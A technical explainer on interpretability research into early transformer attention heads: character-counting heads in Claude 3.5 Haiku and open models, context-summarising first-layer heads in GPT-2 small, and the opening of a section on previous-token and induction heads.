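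7. Repeat the ablations with other heads from the same layer and with directions of equal variance from the head's own output space. Repeat the weight reading with a randomised W_OV, and measure the effect of each ablation on unrelated tasks.
8. If the effect is small, track the projection ratio through the next few layers to look for erasure, and ablate likely backups together with the head before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

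## Worked case: first-layer heads that count characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model needs the number of characters on the current line, but its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets that number. The count begins in layer 0, where a few heads attend to the last newline and to recent tokens and write a rough estimate.

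### The task and the count curve

One of the paper's prompts has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". The last line has 42 characters so far. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a newline, and Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

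For systematic tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed all the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, using 28 line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. The researchers define the character count at a token as the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own.

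A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, although the stream follows a curve rather than a straight line as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions capture 95% of the variance, and within them the 150 points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions.

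Representing the character count along a curve has practical advantages over using a straight line. On a curve, a fixed direction can respond most strongly to counts near 40, which is impossible on a line because the dot product only rises or only falls as the count increases. A line would also need either very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalisation makes this worse, because two points far out on the same ray differ in length but hardly in direction.

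To read the heads, Gurnee and colleagues needed output directions for the character count, so they trained 150 logistic probes together as one classifier, with a weight vector P_c for each count c from 1 to 150. Trained on the residual stream after layer 1, the classifier has a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. Six dimensions capture 82% of the variance among the weight vectors, so the probes overlap a lot, and a write that raises the score for 40 also raises the scores for 35 and 45. Scores also rise slightly again at some distance from the true count. The paper calls this effect ringing, and it comes from packing so many vectors into so few dimensions. A head's write is therefore better read as a profile over all 150 probes than as a score on one of them.

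The researchers first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, because they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. With those probes, the counting heads might have looked meaningless. They then used a crosscoder, a trained dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder, and found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55.

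### A small table from the weights

The reading has the form Dᵀ W_OV E introduced earlier. The output directions are the count probes. For the input directions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all vocabulary tokens with the same number of characters t, which gives one vector E_t for each token length, and added the embedding of the newline as a separate column. Each entry of the table is

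score(c, t) = P_cᵀ W_OV E_t

Each entry in the table shows how much attending to a token of length t raises or lowers the score for count c. With 150 rows and perhaps fifteen columns, the table is small enough to read at a glance, unlike the token-to-token tables with billions of entries.

Averaging the embeddings first does little harm. W_OV is linear, so its output for the average embedding equals the average of its outputs for the separate tokens, apart from differences in the normalisation scale. But averaging hides any variation among tokens of equal length. The table also relies on recorded activations, not just weights, because the probes come from those activations.

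Layer-0 heads can respond to token length because the embeddings already encode it. The average embeddings for lengths 1 to 14 lie roughly on a circle in their first two principal components and oscillate along the third. These three components capture 70% of the variance.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the table for four important layer-0 heads. In all four, short and long tokens push the count estimate in opposite directions, with the direction changing at about 4 characters. Tokens have a mean length of about 4.5 characters and a median of 4, so the heads respond to whether a token is shorter or longer than usual. The newline's column and the exact counts affected differ between heads, which is consistent with their different attention patterns.

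Each of these heads uses the last newline as an attention sink, but for a different stretch of the line. Let s_h be the number of tokens for which head h attends only to the newline. After that, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r_h. If μ is the average token length, which Gurnee and colleagues take to be about 4, the head's two basic estimates are

newline only: s_h × μ characters

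no attention on the newline: (s_h + r_h) × μ characters

The attention weight on the newline depends on how many tokens the line has, and the output-value weights correct for the length of those tokens. In most of the heads, longer tokens also receive somewhat more attention.

### L0H1 step by step

An appendix to the 2026 archival version describes one of these heads, L0H1. The head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

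| Where L0H1 attends | Counts it raises | Counts it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Newline only | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Recent tokens, no newline | About 40 by default | |
| Recent tokens, mostly under 4 characters | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Recent tokens, mostly 5 characters or more | Above 40 | 10–35 |
| Newline and recent tokens | Weighted average of the above | |

The first row makes sense because full attention to the newline means only about three tokens have come since. Three tokens usually have about 15 characters and rarely as many as 30. In the second row, the lack of attention to the newline means the line already has about eight tokens, or 40 characters at five per token. The general formula gives similar estimates of 16 and 40 when s_h = 4, r_h = 6 and μ = 4.

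Suppose a new line begins "Four score and seven years ago our" and each word is one token. After "and", the line has three tokens and 14 characters. L0H1 still attends to the newline, so it raises the scores for counts of 5 to 20, a range that includes the correct count. After "our", the line has seven tokens and 34 characters, and L0H1 divides its attention between the newline and the words. If the newline gets a quarter of the attention, L0H1 writes a quarter of the newline's output plus three quarters of the words' average output, so the estimate falls between the one for the newline and the one for the words.

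The correction for token length matters when the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of characters. For example, eight tokens of two characters each make only 16 characters. By then L0H1 has stopped attending to the newline and its default estimate would be 40, but the short tokens lower the estimate to between 10 and 35.

Once the newline is out of range, L0H1's write depends only on whether the last few tokens were short or long, so its average write is much the same at 60 characters as at 120. Other heads distinguish these counts by attending to the newline further into the line.

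### A counter with one head

The same appendix gives a simpler model of how a single head could count. The head gives all its attention to the newline by default, and each token after the newline takes a fixed share α. After j tokens, the newline has 1 − αj left. The newline's output is zero. Every other token's output points along the same direction u, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token. The write is then

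write = α × (characters since the newline) × u

With α = 0.05 and one unit of output per character, the example line gives these values:

| Tokens since newline | Characters | Attention on newline | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 u |
| 7 | 34 | 0.65 | 1.7 u |
| 20 | 90 | 0 | 4.5 u |
| 40 | 180 | 0 | 4.5 u |

The first four rows follow the formula exactly. At 20 tokens, the head's attention to the newline reaches zero. For the last row, I assumed that the head then attends equally to all 40 tokens, so each gets 1/40 of the attention and the head's output is the average token length, which is the same at 180 characters as at 90.

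The table also shows why the newline is needed. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attended only to the words would write their average length. That average is 5 after four tokens and about 4.9 after seven, so it carries almost no information about the length of the line. With a sink that has zero output, the words' total share of the attention can grow with their number, which turns the average into a sum.

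Softmax makes a constant α hard to achieve. Suppose the exponential of the newline's score is 100 and that of every other token is 1. After j tokens, each token other than the newline gets a weight of 1/(100 + j), which falls as the line grows. After five tokens of four characters, the write is 20/105, or 0.19. After fifty such tokens it is 200/150, or 1.33, so ten times as many characters produce only seven times the write. For the write to be exactly proportional to the number of characters, the newline's score would have to fall as the line gets longer.

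Like this model, L0H1 uses the newline as a sink. But its newline output is nonzero, its attention stays on the newline for several tokens before spreading, and its token outputs change sign at the average length instead of growing from zero.

### Why the sum of several heads bends

Even a perfect single counter of this kind would write along one ray, but the count in Haiku follows a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer-0 counting head in the first three principal components of the probes, each head's output moved almost along a ray. The curve appeared only when they summed the outputs.

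The weighted-average rule explains most of this. Recent tokens have about the same average length near the start of a line as near the end, so their average output hardly changes with the character count. As the newline loses attention, the average write therefore moves in a straight line from the newline's output to that of the recent tokens. This argument assumes that layer-0 values contain no position information, which is true for rotary models but not for GPT-2.

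Head outputs that each move in a straight line can add up to a bent path if they change at different points in the line of text. Suppose one head's output moves steadily from 0 to u₁ over the first 40 characters and then stays there, while another's moves steadily from 0 to u₂ between 40 and 100 characters, with u₁ and u₂ at right angles. In coordinates along u₁ and u₂, the sum is (0.5, 0) at 20 characters, (1, 0) at 40, (1, 0.5) at 70 and (1, 1) at 100, so the path turns a corner at 40. If both outputs moved steadily from 0 to 100 characters, the sum would follow the straight diagonal, even though the heads write in different directions. The heads' different offsets from the newline therefore make the curve possible.

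Gurnee and colleagues tested how well the heads' summed outputs predict the true count. At each token, they took the dot product of the sum with every count probe and used the count with the highest score as the prediction. Five layer-0 heads reached an R² of 0.93. One of the five is a previous-token head, which they leave out of their plots. Eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. If the true counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

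These scores cover only attention heads. The researchers left out the MLP layers because attention outputs affect the count representation four times as much. That is a reasonable simplification, but the MLP effect is not negligible, and a full account of the count would need to include it.

### How layer 1 refines the estimate

The counting heads in layer 1 also respond to the lengths of the tokens they attend to. In addition, they can use the estimate that layer 0 has already written into the stream. To read this second input from the weights, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the count probes for layer 1 by a head's W_OV and then by the count probes for layer 0:

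(layer-1 probes)ᵀ W_OV (layer-0 probes)

The result shows which new counts a layer-1 head promotes for each old estimate. The average outputs of these heads lie on a curve, which is possible because the layer-0 output is already curved and a linear map can preserve that curvature.

This table calls for a little more caution than the layer-0 table because its input columns are probe vectors. These may differ from the directions in which layer 0 writes when other features overlap with the count. They may be close here, since the probes and the average activations have very similar patterns of cosine similarity. The layer-0 table doesn't have this problem because its columns are averages of the embeddings themselves.

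Both layers together make neighbouring counts easier to distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and found that each probe's similarity to its neighbours became more sharply peaked with each layer.

### What reads the count

Later heads compare the count with the width of the earlier lines, which Haiku stores at the newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call these heads boundary heads. They trained another 150 probes, this time for line width, and passed the count and width probes through the query and key weights of one boundary head. In the residual stream, a count probe and a width probe have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The query and key weights raise the similarity to almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

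Three such heads in the same layer respond at different distances from the end of the line, and their combined output gives later layers the number of characters remaining. A component much nearer the model's output then combines this number with the length of the likely next word. The early heads affect the output mainly by changing where later heads attend, so a token-to-token table would probably not have revealed what the early heads do.

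### What the interventions isolate

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed it from the stream at a single early layer. They averaged the activations for each count, found the top k principal components of those averages, and set the stream's projection onto them to zero. The loss rose a lot when the next token was a newline and little otherwise. As a control, they removed a random k-dimensional subspace.

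Like a single random direction, a random subspace is a weak control. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is better evidence, because an edit that simply damaged the residual stream should also have made predictions of ordinary words worse. The researchers acknowledge that the count's subspace could also hold other features in superposition, but think this less likely because the count is active at almost every token.

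A second experiment changed the count instead of deleting it. In the aluminum prompt, the count at "called" is 42. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count c:

patched = original − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is strong evidence that later layers use the count carried by the curve, at least on this prompt.

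The third test changes the input. The researchers found that some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous newline but attend to the string "@@" when it is present. This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, and a line count might sensibly start there. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended partly to "@@", which disrupted the newline prediction.

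They then tried 180 different two-character strings in the same two places. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few strings disrupted the prediction much more, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@". Most of these disruptive strings looked like code or delimiters. Whether the two characters were the same made no clear difference. Strings that drew more attention away from the usual targets tended to do more damage.

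The effect also appeared when the prompt was a direct question about which of two texts was shorter. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option, so it seems to have measured from "@@".

The "@@" result supports the general idea that a counting head's attention target sets where it starts counting. It is less direct evidence about L0H1, because the distracted heads attend from newline to newline. Haiku uses that pattern to measure the width of a finished line, and Gurnee and colleagues say that line width uses a partly different set of heads. Inserting a string also changes the input to every head at once, so a correlation between lost attention and lost probability cannot show which head mattered.

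| Evidence | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Count probes × W_OV × average embeddings | Single heads: what each could write |
| Recorded attention and outputs | Single heads: what each does on the texts examined |
| R² of 0.93 and 0.97 | Sums over 5 and 11 heads, without intervention |
| Zeroing the count subspace | The shared subspace, whichever components wrote to it |
| Substituting another count | The shared subspace, on one prompt |
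| Inserting "@@" and other strings | The attention of several heads together |

None of these interventions removes one head's output while leaving the other heads' outputs in place. The interpretation of L0H1 therefore rests on its weights and recorded behaviour, while the causal evidence is about the curve it contributes to.

Ablating L0H1 alone could test this reading. Most of the change in the head's write happens in roughly the first 40 characters, so replacing that write with its average should reduce the precision of low counts much more than that of high ones. Line-break errors should increase mostly in narrow text. A small effect would not refute the reading, because the other counting heads overlap with L0H1 and the layer-1 heads use token lengths again.

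### The count in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same count in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents to a line width of 150 characters. It measured how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where a break was due, and how well a linear probe could recover the character count at each layer.

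| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across the family | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across the family | 0.49 | 18 |

These models differ from Haiku most clearly in depth. Haiku's count is almost fully readable after layer 1, but none of these models had its best layer among the first two. Heads in layer 0 may still begin the count in these models, with later layers doing more of the counting than in Haiku. The probe's score also predicts behaviour poorly. The two Pythia models have nearly equal scores but very different accuracy, and the Gemma 3 models predict newlines well although the probe for Gemma-3-4B does badly. A single regression direction may fit some curves worse than others.

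GPT-2 XL predicts 20% of newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 64%, so size doesn't explain GPT-2's weakness. T-Tech suspects the training data, particularly how much formatted text it contained. Another possible cause is that GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings while Pythia uses rotary ones. Busigin and Pinter found that models with learned position embeddings also take longer to join split words. Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia can't separate the two explanations.

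The curve appears in most of these models, usually in fewer dimensions. Three principal components capture 94% to 98% of the variance in the average activations, except in GPT-2, where they capture 79%. In the stronger models, the curve makes about one full turn over the 150 characters of a line. A helix alone is weak evidence of a special counting mechanism, because PCA on the averages of almost any smoothly changing quantity tends to produce waves that fit the range sampled.

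*Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) averaged layer-4 activations in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B separately for each combination of character count and line width. The averages form a two-dimensional surface rather than a curve, so the residual stream near this layer also varies with line width. Similarly, larger dictionaries for Haiku contain separate count features for wide and narrow lines.

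In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the causal test that these descriptions lack. They found that in Llama-3.1-8B a linear probe worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and that three components captured 96.8% of the variance in the averages. Removing those three directions sharply increased the model's line-breaking error at every width they tested, while removing three random directions did not.

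They also trained the model to place its layer-5 activations on an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying only the improved helix coordinates back into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. So the model needs the count subspace, but most of the gain came from changes outside the three directions that the training targeted. The same could be true of Haiku. The substitution experiment there shows that the subspace can control a line break, but doesn't show that it holds everything relevant to one.

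Results for other kinds of counting vary more. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, code indentation, table positions and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Bracket depth and table columns were arranged nearly in one dimension, indentation needed about three dimensions, and the size of numbers gave no orderly curve. They tested subspaces by swapping activations between tokens, but measured only a probe's accuracy, so the results do not show that the models use these subspaces.

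The comparison step has a closer match in an open model than the counting step does. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length. When a prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the closing delimiter, much as Haiku stores line width at the newline. In two of the three heads, the query for a position best matches the key for the same length.

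None of these studies applies the count-probe table to the output-value weights of an early head, so neither the newline sink nor the correction for token length has a tested counterpart in an open model yet. Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural place to look, but its count peaks around layer 5, so the search would have to cover several layers. It could use average embeddings as the exact input only in layer 0.

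## First-layer heads that summarise the surrounding text

Haiku's counting heads average over recent tokens and respond to the length of those tokens. In GPT-2 small, six of the twelve first-layer heads average over a longer stretch of text, and their combined output reflects its subject and style. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) derived this output from the model's weights and six numbers measured on a single text. The result predicts which first-layer MLP neurons respond to astronomy, program code or British spelling.

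### Separating position from token

In layer 0 of GPT-2, the key at position j is W_K (e_j + p_j) / σ_j. The scale σ_j depends on both the token embedding e_j and the position embedding p_j, so the key does not split cleanly into a token part and a position part. The six-term expansion of the score described earlier keeps the true σ_j. Gibson approximates it instead. For a head at position i, the key becomes

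k_j ≈ W_K (e_j + p_i) / σ(e_j + p_i) + W_K (p_j − p_i) / σ̄_j

For a given i, the first term depends only on the token at j, and the second only on the position j. The numerators still add up to e_j + p_j, so only the scales are approximate. The first term uses the scale the token would have at the current position. In the second term, σ̄_j is the scale for a token embedding of medium length that is orthogonal to p_j.

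The split works because of the geometry of GPT-2's embeddings. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) shows that position embeddings vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. They are also nearly at right angles to the token embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15. By Pythagoras, a token embedding of length 3.5 and a position embedding of length 3.35 add up to a vector of length 4.84. Making the position embedding 3% longer lengthens the sum by only 1.4%.

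Changing the token matters more and can raise or lower the length by about 20%. This is why the second term contains p_j − p_i rather than p_j alone. Most first-layer heads put most of their attention near the current position, where this difference is small, so a poor estimate of its scale causes little error. The formula is exact at j = i.

Gibson compared the approximate attention patterns with the true ones on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the attention weights. This distance was typically about 0.05 for the six heads, so the approximation puts about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions.

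### Positional kernels

The query q of a layer-0 head depends only on the current token and its position. Let P_j be the position part of the key at j, and E(t) the token part for token t. With a head dimension of 64, the scores are divided by 8. Define

π_j = exp(q·P_j / 8) / Σ_m exp(q·P_m / 8)

f(t) = exp(q·E(t) / 8)

The weights π_j form the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern it would have if every token in the text were the same. The factor f(t) raises or lowers the attention to a particular token. Together they give

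A_ij ≈ π_j f(t_j) / D, where D = Σ_m π_m f(t_m)

Suppose the kernel gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the token at the second position has a factor of 2 while the others have a factor of 1. Then D is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.3, and dividing each product by D gives attention weights of about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15.

Gibson found three kinds of kernel in GPT-2 small's first layer. The kernels tend to move with the current position, and their shape depends only weakly on the current token. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, an earlier post on the same method, sorts the heads as follows.

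| Kernel | Heads | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the last five or so tokens |
| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Falls off over about 50 tokens |
| Close to uniform | 5, 11 | The whole text so far |

The local kernels are suited to joining split words, which fits the earlier finding that heads 4 and 7 favour the first pieces of such words. Head 1 has a slowly decaying kernel, but it attends almost entirely to copies of the current token, so Gibson leaves it out of the summary and uses heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

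### Why the denominator barely moves

The denominator D makes these heads harder to interpret from their weights, because it depends on every token so far. But D is a weighted average of the factors f, and an average over many tokens should vary little between passages.

If we treat the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution,

Var(D) ≤ (Σ_j π_j²) × Var(f)

For a kernel that spreads its weight evenly over m tokens, the squared weights sum to 1/m. If f has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then D has a standard deviation of about 0.22 when the kernel covers five tokens and 0.07 when it covers 50. The denominator is therefore stable only if the kernel is broad, the factors differ little between tokens, or both.

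Real tokens are not independent, so the argument needs an empirical check. Gibson put the token " the" at the current position in various texts and computed D for each of the six heads. Within a text, D was moderately stable from one position to the next. At the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window, D clustered around a central value across 1,000 random texts, more tightly for some heads than for others.

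Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied the most. Gibson attributes this to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), which these heads emphasise to different degrees and whose density varies a lot between texts. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, the first post on these heads, instead describes head 6 as favouring keywords and only head 8 as favouring stop words. Either preference would make D depend on the mix of keywords and stop words.

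Program code, which has few ordinary stop words, produced outlying denominators for heads 6 and 8. In one Java text, head 2's denominator also differed clearly from its value in prose. The denominators were still stable within that text, so the same method can be used for code with separate values.

### Six heads as one sum

Take an MLP neuron in layer 0 with input weights w, and let s be the scale of the normalisation before the MLP. The six heads contribute exactly

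(1/s) Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h w·W_OV^h (e_j + p_j) / σ_j

to the neuron's input, apart from biases. Gibson simplifies this in five steps.

1. Replace each attention pattern with its approximation, π_j f(t_j) / D. The resulting error is at most the total variation distance times the range of the sources' contributions. If those run from −5 to 5 and the distance is 0.05, the error for one head is at most 0.5. It is usually much smaller, because the moved attention would all have to go from one extreme to the other.
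2. Replace p_j with p_i in the value, as if every source token stood at the current position. This discards any information about position that the value vectors carry.
3. Treat s as depending only on the current token and position. This ignores the effect of the surrounding text on the length of the residual stream.
4. Give all six heads the same kernel, the median of their own. This loses small differences in how far back each head looks.
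5. Replace each D with a constant measured on one calibration text. If a head's true denominator is 25% higher than the constant, its contributions come out 25% too large.

The double sum then becomes

input from the six heads ≈ Σ_j π_j c(t_j)

c(t) = Σ_h f_h(t) w·W_OV^h (e_t + p_i) / (s σ(e_t + p_i) D_h)

For a fixed current token and position, c(t) is one number for each vocabulary token. Unlike the table W_in W_OV W_E, it includes the factor f_h(t), so a token that tends to get little attention from the heads has a small contribution even if their output-value matrices would give it a large one. It also sums over the six heads, which have similar attention patterns.

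The fifth step, fixing the denominators, probably introduces the most error. *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates that in prose with a typical density of keywords, this error is at most about 25% for the worst heads, such as 6 and 8, and much less for the others. A wrong denominator rescales everything one head contributes by the same factor, so it cannot change the sign of that head's total, but it can change the sign of the sum across heads when their contributions have opposite signs.

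The calibration text supplies only six numbers, one denominator per head, so it can have little influence on which topics the method finds. Gibson found neurons for subjects the text never mentions.

The formula also limits what information these heads can pass to the MLP. Word order affects the result only through the kernel, so shuffling nearby words would barely change it. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* calls this a bag of tokens. Texts on subjects that share much of their vocabulary, such as topology and mathematics in general, should produce similar writes.

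### Neuron 704 and British spelling

Gibson computed c(t) for every token and each of the 3,072 neurons, with " the" as the current token at position 512. He counted a neuron as context-sensitive if its 20th-largest contribution exceeded 5, so one or two odd tokens were not enough. Well over 100 neurons passed.

Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English. These are some of the 50 tokens at each end of its list.

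| Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|
| " favour", " colour", " centre" | " favor", " color", " center" |
| " organisation", "isation" | " organization", "izations" |
| " programme" | " program" |
| " London", " BBC", " NHS" | " Texas", " GOP", " Iowa" |
| " whilst" | " gotten", " mom" |

Some entries make sense only as pieces of words. The token " recogn" is near the top, while " recognize" is near the bottom. This is probably because GPT-2 has a single token for the American spelling but splits the British one into " recogn" and "ise", which makes the fragment evidence of British spelling.

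Suppose the kernel spreads its weight evenly over 20 tokens, so each has a weight of 0.05. The invented contributions below show how the tokens in a paragraph add up.

| Token | British paragraph | American paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| " colour" or " color" | +8 | −8 |
| " centre" or " center" | +7 | −7 |
| " London" | +6 | +6 |
| " program" | −7 | −7 |
| 16 other tokens at −0.25 each | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | +10 | −20 |
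| Input to the neuron (sum × 0.05) | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The British paragraph gives a positive input although it contains " program", and mentioning London does not make the American one look British. With a decaying kernel, word position also matters. Suppose the ten nearest tokens have a weight of 0.08 each and the ten before them 0.02 each. If " program" is the only one of the four marked words among the nearest ten, the British paragraph's input falls to about −0.36.

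Gibson compares this to naive Bayes classification, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. One difference is that the heads average instead of adding, so doubling the amount of British text, with the same mix of words, doubles the evidence for a naive Bayes classifier but leaves the neuron's input about the same.

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. For neuron 704, according to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, these are mainly price lists full of pound signs, and some automated methods have labelled it a currency neuron. One would expect such lists to score highest on an average, because they consist largely of strong evidence, the repeated "£", while ordinary British prose mixes its distinctive words with neutral ones. The contributions give a better label because they also show the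 spellings, at both ends of the ranking.

Neuron 704 did not activate on the calibration text, so the method did not need an example of what the neuron responds to. However, the contributions describe only the neuron's input. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* notes that neuron 300 also detects British text but writes in the opposite direction, and suggests that the two may partly cancel. If so, removing neuron 704 alone could disturb later layers more than removing both.

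### How well the predictions match

To test the approximation, Gibson replaced the current token with " the", ran the model and recorded the six heads' combined output. The dot product of this output with a neuron's input weights is the heads' true contribution to that neuron. Over 1,000 random texts, the correlation between predicted and true contributions was 0.9485 for the median context-sensitive neuron. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426 (an R² of about 0.86).

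The correlation is 0.9485, so the best possible rescaling of the predictions would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained. Part of the 14% therefore probably comes from predictions that are consistently too high, too low or wrongly scaled. Gibson reports a small systematic bias for some neurons and has no explanation for it.

For each example neuron, Gibson chose one text that should activate it and one that should not. The prediction worked well for neuron 508, which responds to astronomy, on two texts with typical stop-word densities. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious text, the prediction consistently underestimated the contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual stop-word density. The example for British English shows neuron 300 rather than 704.

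These comparisons test the five approximations. The true value used in them also includes only the six heads, so they don't show how much of a neuron's whole input comes from those heads. The first post reports a harder test, which predicted the whole input to neuron 1710 by treating the other six heads as attending only to the current token. The prediction followed the overall shape of the true input and tended to be right about when the neuron was active, but at individual positions it was about 0.5 too high or too low.

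The evidence is weaker for the labels than for the numbers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the labels from each neuron's top 50 tokens, with instructions to leave out neurons dominated by meaningless fragments. Gibson also excluded neurons that seemed to encode offensive stereotypes. Because of these exclusions, the published list cannot show what share of the neurons has a clear meaning. Some labels also fit their tokens only loosely. For example, neuron 1908, labelled "Social Issues and Events", has " having", " due", " whom" and " which" among its top tokens.

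Other neurons may combine two properties. Neuron 1621 has strong positive contributions from years during the two world wars, and DeepSeek-R1 labelled it "Military History". But the first post suggests that it might measure war minus the twenty-first century, based on its negative contributions.

Two studies that started from activations give some independent support. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) labelled head 9 of layer 0 as tracking long-range context, such as headlines and sequential lists. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used an average attention kernel to predict what heads write. In GPT-2, four of the six most predictable heads were layer-0 heads that also ranked among the top eight for the impact of their predicted writes.

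A predictable head may still do something more specific on particular texts. The same study found that the heads in Gemma-2-2B that can carry a task from one prompt to another were among the most predictable on ordinary text. The same could be true of the six heads in GPT-2 small, whose high correlations also come mostly from ordinary text.

Gibson did not ablate any of the heads, so it is untested whether GPT-2 uses their summary to choose spellings or for anything else. Removing one head might have little effect, because the other five average over much the same tokens. A more direct test would take British and American versions of a paragraph that differ only in spelling, and replace the six heads' outputs in the British version with their outputs in the American one. If the model uses the summary for spelling, this should lower its score for " centre" relative to " center" later in the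 text. Repeating the test with neurons 300 and 704 held at their original activations would show how much of the effect goes through them.

### Other tokens, positions and models

The contributions c(t) apply when the current token is " the" at position 512. A different current token changes the query, and therefore the kernel and all the factors f. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes this as probably the largest source of error in its prediction of the whole input. Heads 0 and 2 seem to vary the most with the current token. For most other tokens the post examined, the denominators were consistent across texts, so one could calculate a separate list of contributions for each token, but it is less clear how similar those lists would be.

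Position 512 is a favourable choice. The position part of the score is close to zero near position 500 but reaches about 5 near position 1,000, so variation in the normalisation scale distorts attention more towards the end of the window. Near the start, the end-of-text token that opens each input acts as an attention sink because of its large factor f, which weakens the summary for roughly the first 50 to 100 tokens. A neuron such as 704 would therefore receive less input early in a British text than later, even with the same mix of words.

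In deeper layers, the input does not split exactly into token and position embeddings, so *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates the heads' positional kernels by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts. By this estimate, many layer-1 heads in GPT-2 small appear to attend almost purely by position. These heads could average the first layer's output again, including what its MLP has extracted from word pairs, but the post does not test this.

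The method also applies to models that add a distance-dependent bias to each attention score, such as those with T5 or ALiBi position schemes. The kernel is then the softmax of the biases, so the normalisation scale doesn't have to be approximated. Rotary models are harder because the rotation acts on the token part of the key. A head could in principle prefer one token to another at even positions and reverse that preference at odd ones, so no single f(t) would describe it. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that rotary kernels often depend only weakly on the source token, but Gibson could not rule out such reversals after a preliminary look at the Pythia models.

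## Early heads whose output later heads use: previous-token and duplicate-token heads

The six context heads in GPT-2 small produce output that MLP neurons in the same layer use. Other early heads matter because later attention heads use their output. The best known is the previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it and writes the preceding token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. A later head can then search for that information.

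### The two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. One first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token. Several second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue text that repeats. If "green lamp" has appeared once and "green" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "lamp" in three steps.

1. At "lamp", the previous-token head attends to "green" and adds W_OV e_green to the stream.
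2. At the second "green", the induction head compares its query, which comes from "green", with the key at every position so far. The key at "lamp" includes the vector from step 1, so it matches.
3. The induction head attends to "lamp" and copies it to the output scores.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the early head's output enters the later head through its keys. In Q-composition the output enters through the queries, and in V-composition it enters through the values.

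Step 2 has its own token-to-token table. With W_OV from the previous-token head and W_QK from the induction head, it is

M = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

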